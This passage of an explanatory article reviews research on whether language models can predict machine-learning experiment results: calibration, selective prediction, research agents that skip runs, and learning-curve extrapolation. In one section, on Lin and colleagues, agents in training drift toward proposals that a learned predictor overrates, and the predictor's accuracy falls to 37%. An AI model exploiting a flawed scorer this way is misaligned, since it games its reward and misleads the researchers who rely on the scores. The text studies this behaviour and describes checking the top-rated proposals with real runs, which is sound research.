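In other words, ideas with predictions two standard deviations above average turn out, on average, to be 2*r* standard deviations above average.

Suppose a list has *n* ideas. The highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve is, on average, *m* standard deviations above the mean, where *m* depends on *n* and is about 1.77 for sixteen draws. The best idea therefore has an average gain of *m* × *s*ᵧ. The idea with the highest prediction is, on average, *m* standard deviations above the mean prediction, so its measured gain averages *r* × *m* × *s*ᵧ. The second gain is a share *r*, or √R², of the first. This share is the same for short and long lists because *m* cancels out.

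Both gains are measured from the average idea, so they overstate the improvement over the unchanged system when the average idea makes it worse. Suppose the effects of sixteen proposed changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the average change lowers the score by 1 point. The best change is 1.77 points above average, which is 0.77 points better than leaving the system alone. Opus 5.5's top choice is 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 points above average, so a team that adopted it would gain 0.24 points, only 31% of the gain from the best change. Kimi K3's top choice is 0.64 points above average, so a team that adopted it without testing would lose 0.36 points.

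The bell-curve assumption fits these data only roughly. If both averages are zero, it implies that a forecaster gets the direction right with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. That gives 75% for Opus 5.5 and 62% for Kimi K3, while Bansal and colleagues measured 82% and 69%. One likely reason is that most of the ideas barely changed the score while a few changed it greatly. When only one or two ideas on a list matter, success depends mostly on whether the forecaster spots them, and the formula is only a rough guide.

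### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line to the predicted change as a function of the actual change. Its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5, lower for the others, and only 0.21 for Kimi K3. They treat a slope of 1 as ideal, but a well-calibrated forecaster has a slope of 1 only if its predictions are perfect.

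For example, suppose the effect of a change has a foreseeable part and a part that depends on luck. Each part is either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The best possible forecast is then the foreseeable part.

| Forecast | Luck | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

The actual change averages +1 when the forecast is +1 and −1 when the forecast is −1. Nobody could improve on this forecaster. Yet it forecast only +1 for the change of +2 and only −1 for the change of −2. A line fitted to the forecasts as a function of the actual changes has a slope of 0.5. By Bansal and colleagues' standard, the forecaster underestimates every large change by half.

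R² in this example is also 0.5, and it always equals the slope when the forecaster is calibrated. The slope of predicted changes (*X*) on actual changes (*Y*) is Cov(*X*,*Y*)/Var(*Y*), where Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. If the forecaster is calibrated, the actual change equals the prediction plus an error unrelated to the prediction, so Cov(*X*,*Y*) = Var(*X*) and the slope is Var(*X*)/Var(*Y*). R² is Cov(*X*,*Y*)²/[Var(*X*) × Var(*Y*)], which reduces to the same ratio.

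Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 should therefore be compared with its R² of 0.49, and by that standard it is slightly too steep. A team choosing experiments knows the prediction and wants to know the result, so it needs the slope of the actual change as a function of the predicted one. Bansal and colleagues don't report this slope, but the two slopes multiply to give R², so it can be calculated from the figures they do report as 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain was about 0.8 on average, so its predictions were a little too large.

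The same division gives 0.72 for Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, 0.68 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for Kimi K3, so all five models exaggerated. A forecaster that really underestimated would have a slope below its R². The invented forecaster of changes A to D, near the start, is an example, with a slope of 0.35 and an R² of 0.62.

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1, the actual change averaged 0.8, so its predictions should be multiplied by 0.8 to correct them. When a change turned out to be very large, the models had usually predicted something smaller, but dividing Opus 5.5's predictions by 0.61 to correct for this would make them worse. A prediction of 1 would become 1.64, about twice the actual average. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments also needed shrinking, by about half.

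### Predicting the score itself

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can predict the scores of experiments from TasteVal, a benchmark whose tasks they kept unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers. They used 1,173 experiments, some designed by people and some by models, from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. For each experiment, the forecasting model read the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the new score.

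To compare tasks with different units, they divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If the first three scores are 3.10, 3.00 and 3.04, the changes are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. A prediction that misses the fourth score by 0.035 then has a scaled error of 0.5. They capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors would not dominate the average.

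Predicting that the next score will equal the last one requires no knowledge of machine learning and gives an average scaled error of 0.608. Predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because of luck. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this noise floor at 0.211 by running 24 experiments nine more times each with new seeds. The true floor is probably higher, since their estimate leaves out the variation that arises when a coding agent carries out the same description in different ways. At least a third of the error from repeating the last score is therefore unavoidable.

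The best error is about 0.41, so models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, or about 43% if the gap is measured from the better of the simple baselines, 0.561. A typical prediction misses by roughly two-fifths of the usual change from one experiment to the next. That is accurate enough to tell a large improvement from a large setback, but many useful improvements are smaller than the error. The researchers did not have people make the same predictions, so nobody knows whether an expert would do better.

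The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to the trend and extended it. On that curve, models close 90% of the gap by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031), which would bring the error to about 0.25. A straight line falling 0.05 a year reaches that error around the end of 2029, so the date doesn't depend much on which of these two shapes is right.

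The forecast depends more on whether progress continues at all. The researchers fixed the lower end of their curve at the noise floor, so the fit assumes that models will eventually reach it and cannot show whether progress would stop at, say, 0.35. The interval accounts for chance in which attempts they sampled, but it treats the four tasks as fixed, so it excludes uncertainty about whether other tasks would show the same trend.

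### Large runs, new ideas and failures

None of these tests involves the experiments that delay research most, such as training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Bansal and colleagues' runs lasted minutes, and TasteVal's used a single chip. The published pairs cover a wider range of methods, but choosing the better of two finished methods is a different task from predicting the result of a large training run. Models might predict large runs better if small-scale results give them more evidence, or worse if problems appear only at scale.

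The tests also contain few really new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final entries that models submitted in TasteVal, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. It found no component that was not already in the literature. The human entries were similar, with 20% tuning a known recipe, 72% combining known parts and 8% modifying one. Forecasters that learn from past papers should do best on such experiments. The 33 unpublished prompting methods come closest to a test on new ideas, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did worse on them than on published ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

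The published pairs leave out failed ideas that researchers tried and dropped without reporting. Bansal and colleagues and Jaffe and Sherburn kept changes that made the score worse but excluded runs that produced no score, so their forecasters did not have to predict whether a run would produce one. In a real project, a run may crash or stop early, and the chance of that affects whether it is worth starting. Of the forecasters described so far, only Ko and colleagues' small model, which predicts error messages as well as scores, addresses such failures.

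## Do forecasters know which of their predictions to trust?

Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of a change for 82% of the ideas in Bansal and colleagues' test. A team that wants to skip some of its runs also needs to know which predictions are likely to be wrong.

Suppose two forecasters each predict whether 100 changes will help or hurt, and each gets 75 right. The first has the same 75% chance of being right about every change, so about a quarter of the predictions a team accepts will be wrong, whichever experiments it skips. The second knows the answer for 50 changes, guesses the rest, and can tell the team which are which. The team can accept the 50 known answers without error and run experiments for the other 50. When a question has many possible answers, even a forecaster who is right only half the time could replace half the experiments if she knew which of her predictions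 were right. Knowing this matters less for screening, where real runs expose the mistakes.

A well-calibrated forecaster may still not know which of its predictions to trust, so *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on language models' confidence, separates calibration from the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, often called discrimination. Replacing experiments with predictions requires both calibration and discrimination.

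### Predicting 405 experiments in the natural sciences

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on 405 questions about experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The questions came from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. One question is whether X-ray measurements will show that palladium oxide is the catalyst when a solution releases hydrogen, and the correct answer is that it is not. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, 28% require a number, and 32% require an answer in the forecaster's own words.

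Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, answered without web search and got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. Human experts got about 20%. They were right on 9% of the numerical questions, 22% of those they answered in their own words, and 27% of the multiple-choice questions, which is about what guessing would give. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for nearly every model, and the same would probably happen on BrainBench.

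Each forecaster also rated every question from 1 to 5 for confidence in the answer, difficulty, and feasibility, meaning how predictable the outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right on 3% of the questions they rated least feasible and 76% of those they rated most feasible. Sehwag and colleagues report that models were right on about 20% of questions, however they rated their confidence or the question's feasibility.

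The detailed results are slightly more favorable to the models. GPT-5.2 was right on 8% of the answers it rated 2 for confidence and 24% of those it rated 4. Some of that difference probably comes from the question format, since GPT-5.2 was less confident about numerical questions and did worse on them. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 28% of the questions it rated 4 for feasibility but only 14% of the few it rated 5. OpenAI's o3 gave 95% of its answers the same confidence, so its ratings were of little use for telling good predictions from bad ones.

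Giving models background facts that experts had selected from earlier research raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but their confidence stayed roughly the same.

### How good is the evidence about the experts?

For the human result, one person answered each question. The published percentages for degrees and specialisms fit a group of 39 people, who would have answered about ten questions each. Only 49 answers received the top feasibility rating, so the 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and more if a few people gave most of those ratings.

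Sehwag and colleagues tried to match the experts to the questions, but did not always succeed. The specialisms they list for the particle physics questions include zoology, and those for the catalysis questions include educational technology. A zoologist can easily tell that she can't predict the result of a particle collision. Some of the experts' apparent ability to judge their own predictions could therefore be the ability to recognise an unfamiliar field. That would not help a specialist choose between two experiments in her own laboratory.

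The experts also had some advantages over the models. They rated the feasibility of each question once, and in a published example the expert did so after reading the background facts and answering twice. The same expert cited particular figures in earlier papers, while the models could not search for anything. Any experts who found a closely related result would naturally have rated the question as feasible and answered it correctly.

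Looking things up probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible. The experts had evidently recognized something that made these questions predictable even without web search. A team could therefore have a person choose which outcomes are predictable and a model predict them.

However, the experts' ratings of their own confidence were a much weaker guide to their accuracy, which rose only from 12% at the lowest confidence level to 30% at the highest. The study is reasonable evidence that experts can pick out a minority of predictable experiments, but the 76% figure is too uncertain to use for planning. The study also provides no direct evidence about machine learning, which was not among its subjects.

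### Choosing how many experiments to skip

A forecaster that can decline to answer makes selective predictions. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error. The usual method is to accept predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and refer the rest to a person or, here, to a real experiment. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage but normally raises selective risk too.

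The table uses the experts' feasibility ratings in SciPredict to show what would have happened if a team had skipped every experiment with at least a given rating and used the expert's prediction instead.

| Lowest rating accepted | Experiments skipped | Coverage | Error rate among those skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 | 12% | 24% |
| 4 | 156 | 39% | 58% |
| 3 | 205 | 51% | 65% |
| 2 | 340 | 84% | 76% |
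| 1 | 405 | 100% | 80% |

A team that could tolerate one wrong prediction in four could skip 12% of the experiments, but one that needed nine in ten to be right could skip none, because no threshold gets the error rate below 24%. Sorting by the experts' confidence instead works much worse. Accepting predictions they rated 4 or 5 for confidence would skip 41% of the experiments, but 71% of those predictions would be wrong. Doing the same with GPT-5.2's confidence would skip 79% of the experiments with an error rate of 76%, barely better than its 79% error rate over all the questions.

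The team has to choose its threshold before it knows the new results, so it needs a record of past predictions and outcomes. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses such a record to set a threshold for a neural network. The method guarantees, with high probability, that the error rate stays below a chosen level.

Strict guarantees need a lot of data. If the true error rate above a threshold were 5%, the chance of 59 correct predictions in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team would therefore need 59 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%. Lin and colleagues estimated 45 GPU-hours for one small language model, so running 59 experiments of that size to check the predictions would take about 2,650 GPU-hours.

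### When models' confidence does track accuracy

On other tasks, models' confidence has tracked their accuracy better than in SciPredict. On BrainBench, for example, models were right more often when they were more confident. Mule and colleagues found that their trained forecasters' confidence matched their accuracy well on pairs of research ideas where the choice did not change with the order of the options, but the raw probabilities were otherwise often overconfident. A team can identify these consistent choices by asking every question twice, with the order of the options swapped.

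How researchers measure confidence also matters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the probability a model gives to the words of its answer with the model's own check of that answer. On a set of school science questions, using the average word probability to decide which answers to accept let the small model Qwen-7B answer only 1% of the questions at an error rate of 10%. Using the model's own checks let it answer 46%. The improvement was much smaller on a second set of questions, where another way of using the word probabilities worked better. The questions in both sets have known answers, so success on them doesn't show that a model can judge its forecasts of new experiments.

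Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested something closer to forecasting in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They built 96,000 tasks from real data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells depend on, and how genetic variants relate to human traits. In each task, the model reads a hypothesis and up to sixteen results from other experiments, then gives the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses are true.

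Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74%. But the probabilities they stated were too low on average. Igoe and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *θ*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

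These models therefore had useful discrimination but poor calibration, while the models in SciPredict did poorly on both. The difference could arise because these models are newer, because they were given related results, or because judging a single hypothesis is easier than producing an answer. The direction of the error also varies between tasks, so no fixed correction would suit them all. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study across a range of tasks, found that models, like people, were on average more confident than accurate.

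### Repairing a forecaster's confidence

The simplest way to correct a forecaster's confidence is to compare its past confidence with its past accuracy and adjust. Suppose a forecaster is right only 75% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%. Its odds are 9 to 1 but should be 3 to 1. Taking the square root of the odds corrects this, and also turns 99% into about 91% and 60% into about 55%. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of 2. In general, the method raises the odds to the power 1/*T* and chooses the *T* that best fits the past outcomes. Platt scaling, a related method, also multiplies the odds by a constant, so it can correct probabilities that are too low or too high on average.

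If the stated number is the chance that a prediction is right, these methods don't change how the predictions rank by confidence. The team can still skip the same experiments with the same number of errors, but it can better estimate how many errors to expect. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of their specially trained models without changing discrimination.

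Training can improve both. Igoe and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with the Brier score as its penalty. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty for saying *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by giving its honest probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The most accurate version, trained with another proper scoring rule, had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. That was better than either of the much larger commercial models.

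They also used the trained model to calculate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most. The first experiment it chose removed about 2.5 times as much uncertainty as the best commercial model's first choice, but they measured uncertainty with one of their own trained models. The method was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose, as measured by the probability assigned to the correct conclusion.

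A forecaster of numerical results needs an interval instead of a probability. Conformal prediction builds one from past errors. Suppose a team has predictions and results for 99 finished experiments, and the 90th smallest error is 1.5 points. For the next experiment, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.5 points. If the new experiment is like a random draw from the same pool, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 when ranked with the other 99. The result falls inside the interval if that rank is 90 or lower, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing it.

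This works even for a bad forecaster, but the interval will be wide. If the predicted gain is 1 point, an interval of plus or minus 1.5 doesn't establish whether the change helps. The 90% is also an average over experiments, so the intervals could contain nearly every result of routine tuning but a much smaller share of the results of unusual changes.

### Why repairs fail on new kinds of experiments

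All these repairs assume that the relationship between predictions and results will stay the same. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 predictions with 90% confidence. Of the 80 about routine tuning, 76 were right, and of the 20 about new methods, 11 were right. Since 87 were right overall, the team corrects 90% to 87%. If its next project consists entirely of new methods, only about 55% of the predictions made with 90% confidence will be right, and the team can't tell that from the corrected number. It could correct the two kinds of prediction separately, but only after running enough experiments on new methods.

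The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is especially fragile because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. It cites evidence that even informative self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar material.

Igoe and colleagues tested this by training a model on two of their biological fields and testing it on the third. Its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. A forecaster like this is fairly safe, because it mostly gives probabilities near 50% and the team still runs the experiments, but it saves no time.

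The calibration may have held across all three fields only because half of the hypotheses in each were true. Suppose a forecaster calibrated on hypotheses that are true half the time gives a change an 80% chance of helping, or odds of 4 to 1. In Andrej Karpathy's two-day run, only 20 of 700 changes helped, which gives starting odds of 1 to 34. Evidence of the same strength would raise those odds to 4 to 34, or a probability of about 11%. A team that knew the new success rate could make this correction, but it would first have to run enough experiments to estimate the rate.

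A team that runs only the experiments with uncertain predictions never learns how often its confident predictions are wrong. It can find out by running a random sample of the experiments it would otherwise skip. Suppose it accepts 200 predictions, believing that 5% are wrong, and tests 20 of them. If 20% are actually wrong, the team has about a 99% chance of finding at least one error. It can keep working while those tests run, but it may have to redo any work that relied on wrong predictions.

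## Do predictions save time when research agents use them?

A research agent is a language model that runs experiments by itself. It proposes a change to a machine learning program, writes the code, runs it, and uses the score to decide what to try next. Writing a change usually takes much less time than testing it, so the agent can propose far more changes than it can run. A predictor can help it choose which ones to run. The predictor is useful if the agent then gets a better result, or the same result sooner.

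Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this at Meta. They used an existing agent that keeps a record of every program it has run, together with its score, and they added a predictor. A typical round has five steps:

1. The agent takes the program with the best score so far.
2. A language model writes fifteen modified versions of it, each independently of the others.
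3. The predictor compares the versions two at a time in a knockout tournament. For each pair, it reads both plans, both programs, and a selection of earlier programs with their scores.
4. The agent runs the winner and never runs the other fourteen.
5. The new score joins the record, so the predictor can use it in the next round.

Foster and colleagues had found language models unreliable at predicting actual scores, so they use the predictor only to choose the more promising of two versions. Without the predictor, the agent writes one version and runs it, which amounts to choosing at random.

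Each agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 tasks and repeated every task ten times. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent had produced on a task, and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among fifteen versions | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Predictor, reasoning only | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Predictor with five-minute pilot runs | 0.729 | 15.5 |
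| Best validation score after running all fifteen | 0.748 | – |
| Best test score after running all fifteen | 0.759 | – |

In the version with pilot runs, the predictor first spends about five minutes trying cut-down versions of the programs, for example with less data or fewer passes over it. Foster and colleagues told the predictor it had 45 minutes, because it otherwise tended to stop early. The time spent on pilot runs counts towards the 24 hours, so the agent with pilot runs made slower progress at first, but it finished with a higher score.

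Neither predictor shortened any full run, but better choices let an agent with a single chip reach a given score in fewer of them.

The improvement is modest. A randomly chosen run with either predictor beat a randomly chosen run without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals extend down to almost 50%. The 14.9 hours also exclude the predictor's reasoning time, but this is only about 40 minutes in 24 hours, and counting it lowers the final score from 0.711 to 0.708.

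The nine hours saved and the gain of 0.027 points are two measures of the same improvement, though the hours sound more impressive. Progress usually slows towards the end of a search. Suppose an unguided agent scores 0.66 after fifteen hours and needs nine more to reach 0.684. An agent that is only 0.024 points ahead at fifteen hours has saved those nine hours. Speed-ups measured this way depend heavily on how much the unguided agent's progress has slowed.

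This makes it hard to compare speed-ups between systems. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also predicts which programs are better and runs only the most promising. They report that it reached its results six times faster than an agent without prediction, considered 3.2 times as many programs, and performed 6% better. Yet the best predictor they tested picked the better of two programs only 61.5% of the time, and its rankings of whole lists had a rank correlation of about 0.23 with the true order. The sixfold speed-up probably doesn't show that their predictor is better than Meta's, which gave a 1.6-fold speed-up.

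### How much would perfect selection gain?

The last two rows of the table show what a perfect predictor could have achieved. Foster and colleagues ran all fifteen versions in every round and let the agent keep the best, but counted only the chosen version's running time. When the agent chose by the actual validation score, which guides its search and is measured on held-out data, the final result rose from 0.684 to 0.748, a gain of 0.064. Reasoning alone achieved 42% of that gain, and reasoning with pilot runs achieved 70%. Choosing by the score on the hidden test data, which no real agent could see, reached only 0.759.

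A much better predictor would have added little here, because even perfect selection by validation score closed only a fifth of the gap between the unguided agent and the best published results.

One reason is that a predictor can choose only from the versions it is given. The same language model wrote all fifteen, and if none contains a good idea, even perfect predictions don't help. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, a list ten times as long raises the best available gain by only half, because the best of sixteen is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 160 is about 2.67. Another reason is that each round still takes a full run, so perfect choices don't give the agent many more rounds in its 24 hours.

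The limit of 0.748 applies to choosing the version with the best score in the current round, which isn't always the best one to build on. A predictor that could tell which version would lead to the best results several rounds later might exceed 0.748, and Foster and colleagues instructed theirs to look for long-term promise. Better proposals would raise the limit itself.

The same comparison can be used to measure the predictor against having more chips. A team with fifteen chips could run all fifteen versions at once and keep the best, without a predictor. It would do slightly worse than 0.748, because each round would last as long as its slowest run. The predictor with pilot runs therefore gave an agent with one chip roughly 70% of the benefit of having fifteen.

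Many of the predictor's individual choices must have been wrong. In separate tests on pairs of programs from earlier searches, GPT-5 picked the more promising one 65% of the time by reasoning alone and 79% with five-minute pilot runs. In a knockout tournament among fifteen versions, nearly every version needs four wins in a row. If the best version had a 65% chance of winning each comparison, it would win the tournament 18% of the time (0.65⁴). With a 79% chance, it would win 39% of the time. A random choice would find the best version 7% of the time. These figures are rough, and the best version should do better because large differences are easier to spot. The agent can also do well without the best version if it usually avoids bad ones.

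### What records of past experiments add

Foster and colleagues' predictor reads earlier scores from the same search. When it cited at least five of them in its written reasons, its choice was right 81% of the time, compared with 65% when it cited none. This doesn't prove that the scores caused the improvement, because some choices may have had more relevant history to cite.

Wang and colleagues, at Amazon, tested whether such records improve predictions. They used 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. Each setting has a starting system, such as a small language model with a fixed training recipe, and each experiment measures the effect of a change to that system. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it had not seen, with and without records of other experiments.

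Across the five settings tested, records from the same setting raised the mean rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.506 to 0.774. When the predictor screened sixteen changes and picked three, the records reduced the gain lost by missing the best one by an average of 58%. Even a few records seemed to help. In the setting that trains a model to write code by trial and error, 34 records raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

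Longer reasoning helped much less than adding records. In one setting, which used a 100-million-parameter language model, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding 320 records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with thirteen language models, and the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest model without them.

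This is probably because the predictor lacked facts that reasoning could not supply. For example, raising the learning rate helps if the current rate is too low and hurts if it is too high, and general knowledge of machine learning may not be enough to tell which is true for a particular model and dataset. A record of an earlier experiment in which a slightly lower rate made the model worse is strong evidence that the current rate is not too high. Records also show how large effects tend to be in that setting. Longer reasoning was more useful in Bansal and colleagues' test, where some outcomes could almost be read from the code.

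However, part of the benefit came from having records of similar changes. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median effect. In the 100-million-parameter setting, it reached a rank correlation of 0.78, well above Opus 5 without records. Many of the tested changes were probably close to ones already on record, so records should help less with an idea unlike any tried before.

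### Do records from one setting help in another?

Wang and colleagues tested the predictor on five settings that train small language models from scratch. For each setting, they gave it 244 records from the other four and none from the setting itself. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. The correlation improved in all five settings, although in two the improvement could be due to chance. The gain lost by picking the wrong three changes out of sixteen roughly halved on average, but it did not fall in one setting.

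Predicting a change's effect by copying the results of similar changes worked badly here. One proposal was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Most similar changes had helped in the other settings, so this method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the new setting, Nanochat, already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, presumably because it took Nanochat's existing recipe into account.

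A past result is useful only if the predictor can work out what the same change would do to a different starting point. Language models can do this to some extent. Across the five settings, Opus 5 ranked changes better with records from elsewhere than without them, while the method based on resemblance did worse than Opus 5 did without records.

Records from other model families may be less useful for proposing changes than for judging them. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to propose improvements to a family of models, giving it records from other families raised the average measured gain of its proposals only from 20.2 to 21.6 thousandths of a bit per byte.

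### The cost of the records

Wang and colleagues then tested whether records help over several rounds. In each of eight rounds, sixteen new changes to the 100-million-parameter model became available, and the predictor chose three to run and added the results to its records. After 24 choices, the best change found by a predictor that started with 244 records from the same setting was 15.8% better than the best found by one that started with none. With 244 records from other settings, the best change was 11.6% better.

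Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring sixteen changes with Opus 5 costs $6.30, compared with $127 for one typical experiment. The records are expensive, though, because each one requires an experiment. Experiments in this setting averaged about 18 GPU-hours, so the 24 chosen runs represent about 430 GPU-hours and the 244 records about 4,400. Each test had only 128 candidates, so a team could have run them all in about 2,300 GPU-hours, roughly half what the records took, and found the best one without a predictor.

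Acquiring records for a single project is therefore not worthwhile. It makes sense to use records when a team already has them from earlier work or can reuse them in many later projects, which is why transfer between settings matters. Most of the advantage goes to organisations that have already run thousands of experiments and kept the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction could concentrate advantages in this way, and they recommend keeping records of failed experiments as well as successful ones. A predictor given only successes would have little evidence about which changes do harm.

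Predictors can also need far more records than this. Ko and colleagues trained a small model to predict what a program will print, using 497,056 past runs from the 17 tasks they also tested it on. On new programs for those tasks, 78% of its predicted outputs matched the real ones. On three tasks left out of the training, 53% matched, which was still better than much larger models did without the training.

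### When an agent acts on a predicted result

Ko and colleagues' agent replaces some of its runs with confident predictions. They tried five ways of using the predictions, including one in which the agent revises a program several times in a row. With that method, an average trial spent 8.3 hours running programs when the agent ran every program it selected, and 5.7 hours when it skipped runs with confident predictions. The original agent, which had no predictor, spent 9.9 hours. Skipping runs caused no clear loss of quality with any of the five methods.

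The model's confidence helped moderately in choosing which runs to skip. In a separate test with one of the methods, the agent used 19% less running time than a version that skipped runs at random, and the two finished with similar results.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Lin, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) used predictions on a much larger scale, in place of most runs when training the agents themselves.

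Lin and colleagues tested a predictor with a fixed set of 100 records to measure how far such training drifts towards proposals that the predictor overrates. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end, it was right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing, because the agent's proposals had shifted towards ones the predictor misjudged. For example, it predicted that a certain optimizer change would help Nanochat, but the change did harm. That change's share of the agent's proposals for Nanochat rose from 30% to 79%.

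The team largely solved this by running the proposals that the predictor rated highest and adding the results to its records. The harmful change's share fell to 8%, and the predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. When the team used the same number of real runs to check randomly chosen proposals instead, the resulting agent's proposals gained an average of 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 17.1 when the team checked the highest-rated ones. An overestimate does the most damage when it puts a bad idea at the top of the list, and a random check will often miss it.

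Yang and colleagues ran about a tenth of the attempts for real throughout training. They treated each predicted score as the true score plus a systematic error and a random error, and corrected for each error separately. For the systematic error, they fit a non-decreasing curve to the pairs of predicted and real scores, then used it to adjust all the predictions. If attempts predicted to score 0.8 usually score 0.6, the curve lowers those predictions to 0.6.

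For the random error, they give real scores more weight in training. The weight of a real score relative to a predicted one is

ρ = 1 + *e*²/*e*₀²,

where *e*² is the current average squared error of the adjusted predictions, and *e*₀² is the same quantity at the end of a warm-up period. At that point the weight is 2, so if a tenth of the scores are real, they have 18% of the total weight. If the squared error later becomes four times as large, the weight rises to 5 and the real scores' share to 36%. When the predictions get worse, the agent therefore learns more from real runs.

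The fitted curve cannot reverse the predictor's order, so it could not correct a predictor like the one that fell to 37%. The best-fitting curve for such a predictor would be nearly flat, so the predictions would have almost no influence and training would have to rely on the real runs.

Yang and colleagues report that training was three to four times faster with this method and that the resulting agents did as well as or better than those trained only on real runs. Although the method cut the number of runs tenfold, the speed-up was smaller, partly because the agent still needs time to write its programs.

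These savings apply to training an agent, whose proposals still need real runs when it does research. Foster and colleagues' agent waits for a result in every round. Wang and colleagues' eight rounds involved no waiting, because the team had measured all the candidates beforehand and revealed each one's result when the predictor chose it. That setup measures the quality of the choices but not the time saved, and no result could lead to a new proposal. Nearly all the evidence about agents doing research therefore concerns screening. The exception is Ko and colleagues' agent, which started its next revision from predicted results, on small tasks that its predictor had learned from about half a million earlier runs.

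## How early can a training run be judged from its first part?

Most of the forecasters described so far judged a run before it started. A team can also start the run and predict the rest from the first part of its learning curve, a plot of the model's loss or score against training time. Experienced researchers often look at the start of this curve and stop a run that is doing badly. Stopping a run because its predicted final result is poor is called early termination, and researchers have been automating it for more than a decade.

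### Fitting a curve to the start of a run

Loss usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A common formula for this shape is the power law with an offset,

*L*(*t*) = *c* + *a* × *t*^(−*b*),

where *t* is the training time, *c* is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches, *a* is the distance above *c* at *t* = 1, and *b* sets how fast that distance shrinks.

Suppose a 64-hour run has a loss of 4.0 after one hour, 3.0 after four and 2.5 after sixteen. The loss fell by 1.0 the first time the training time quadrupled and by 0.5 the second time. Under a power law, every quadrupling shrinks the distance to *c* by the same factor, so the falls shrink by that factor too, which here is one half. The next falls would be 0.25, 0.125 and so on, adding up to 0.5. So *c* is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, *a* is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, and *b* is 0.5, because 4^(−0.5) is one half. After a quarter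 of the run, the formula therefore gives a predicted final loss of 2.25.

Real measurements fluctuate, though. If the loss at sixteen hours had been 2.45 or 2.55, the same calculation would have given a final loss of 2.15 or 2.35. An error of 0.05 in that one measurement causes an error of 0.10 in the forecast, and the forecast error would be larger for a longer run.

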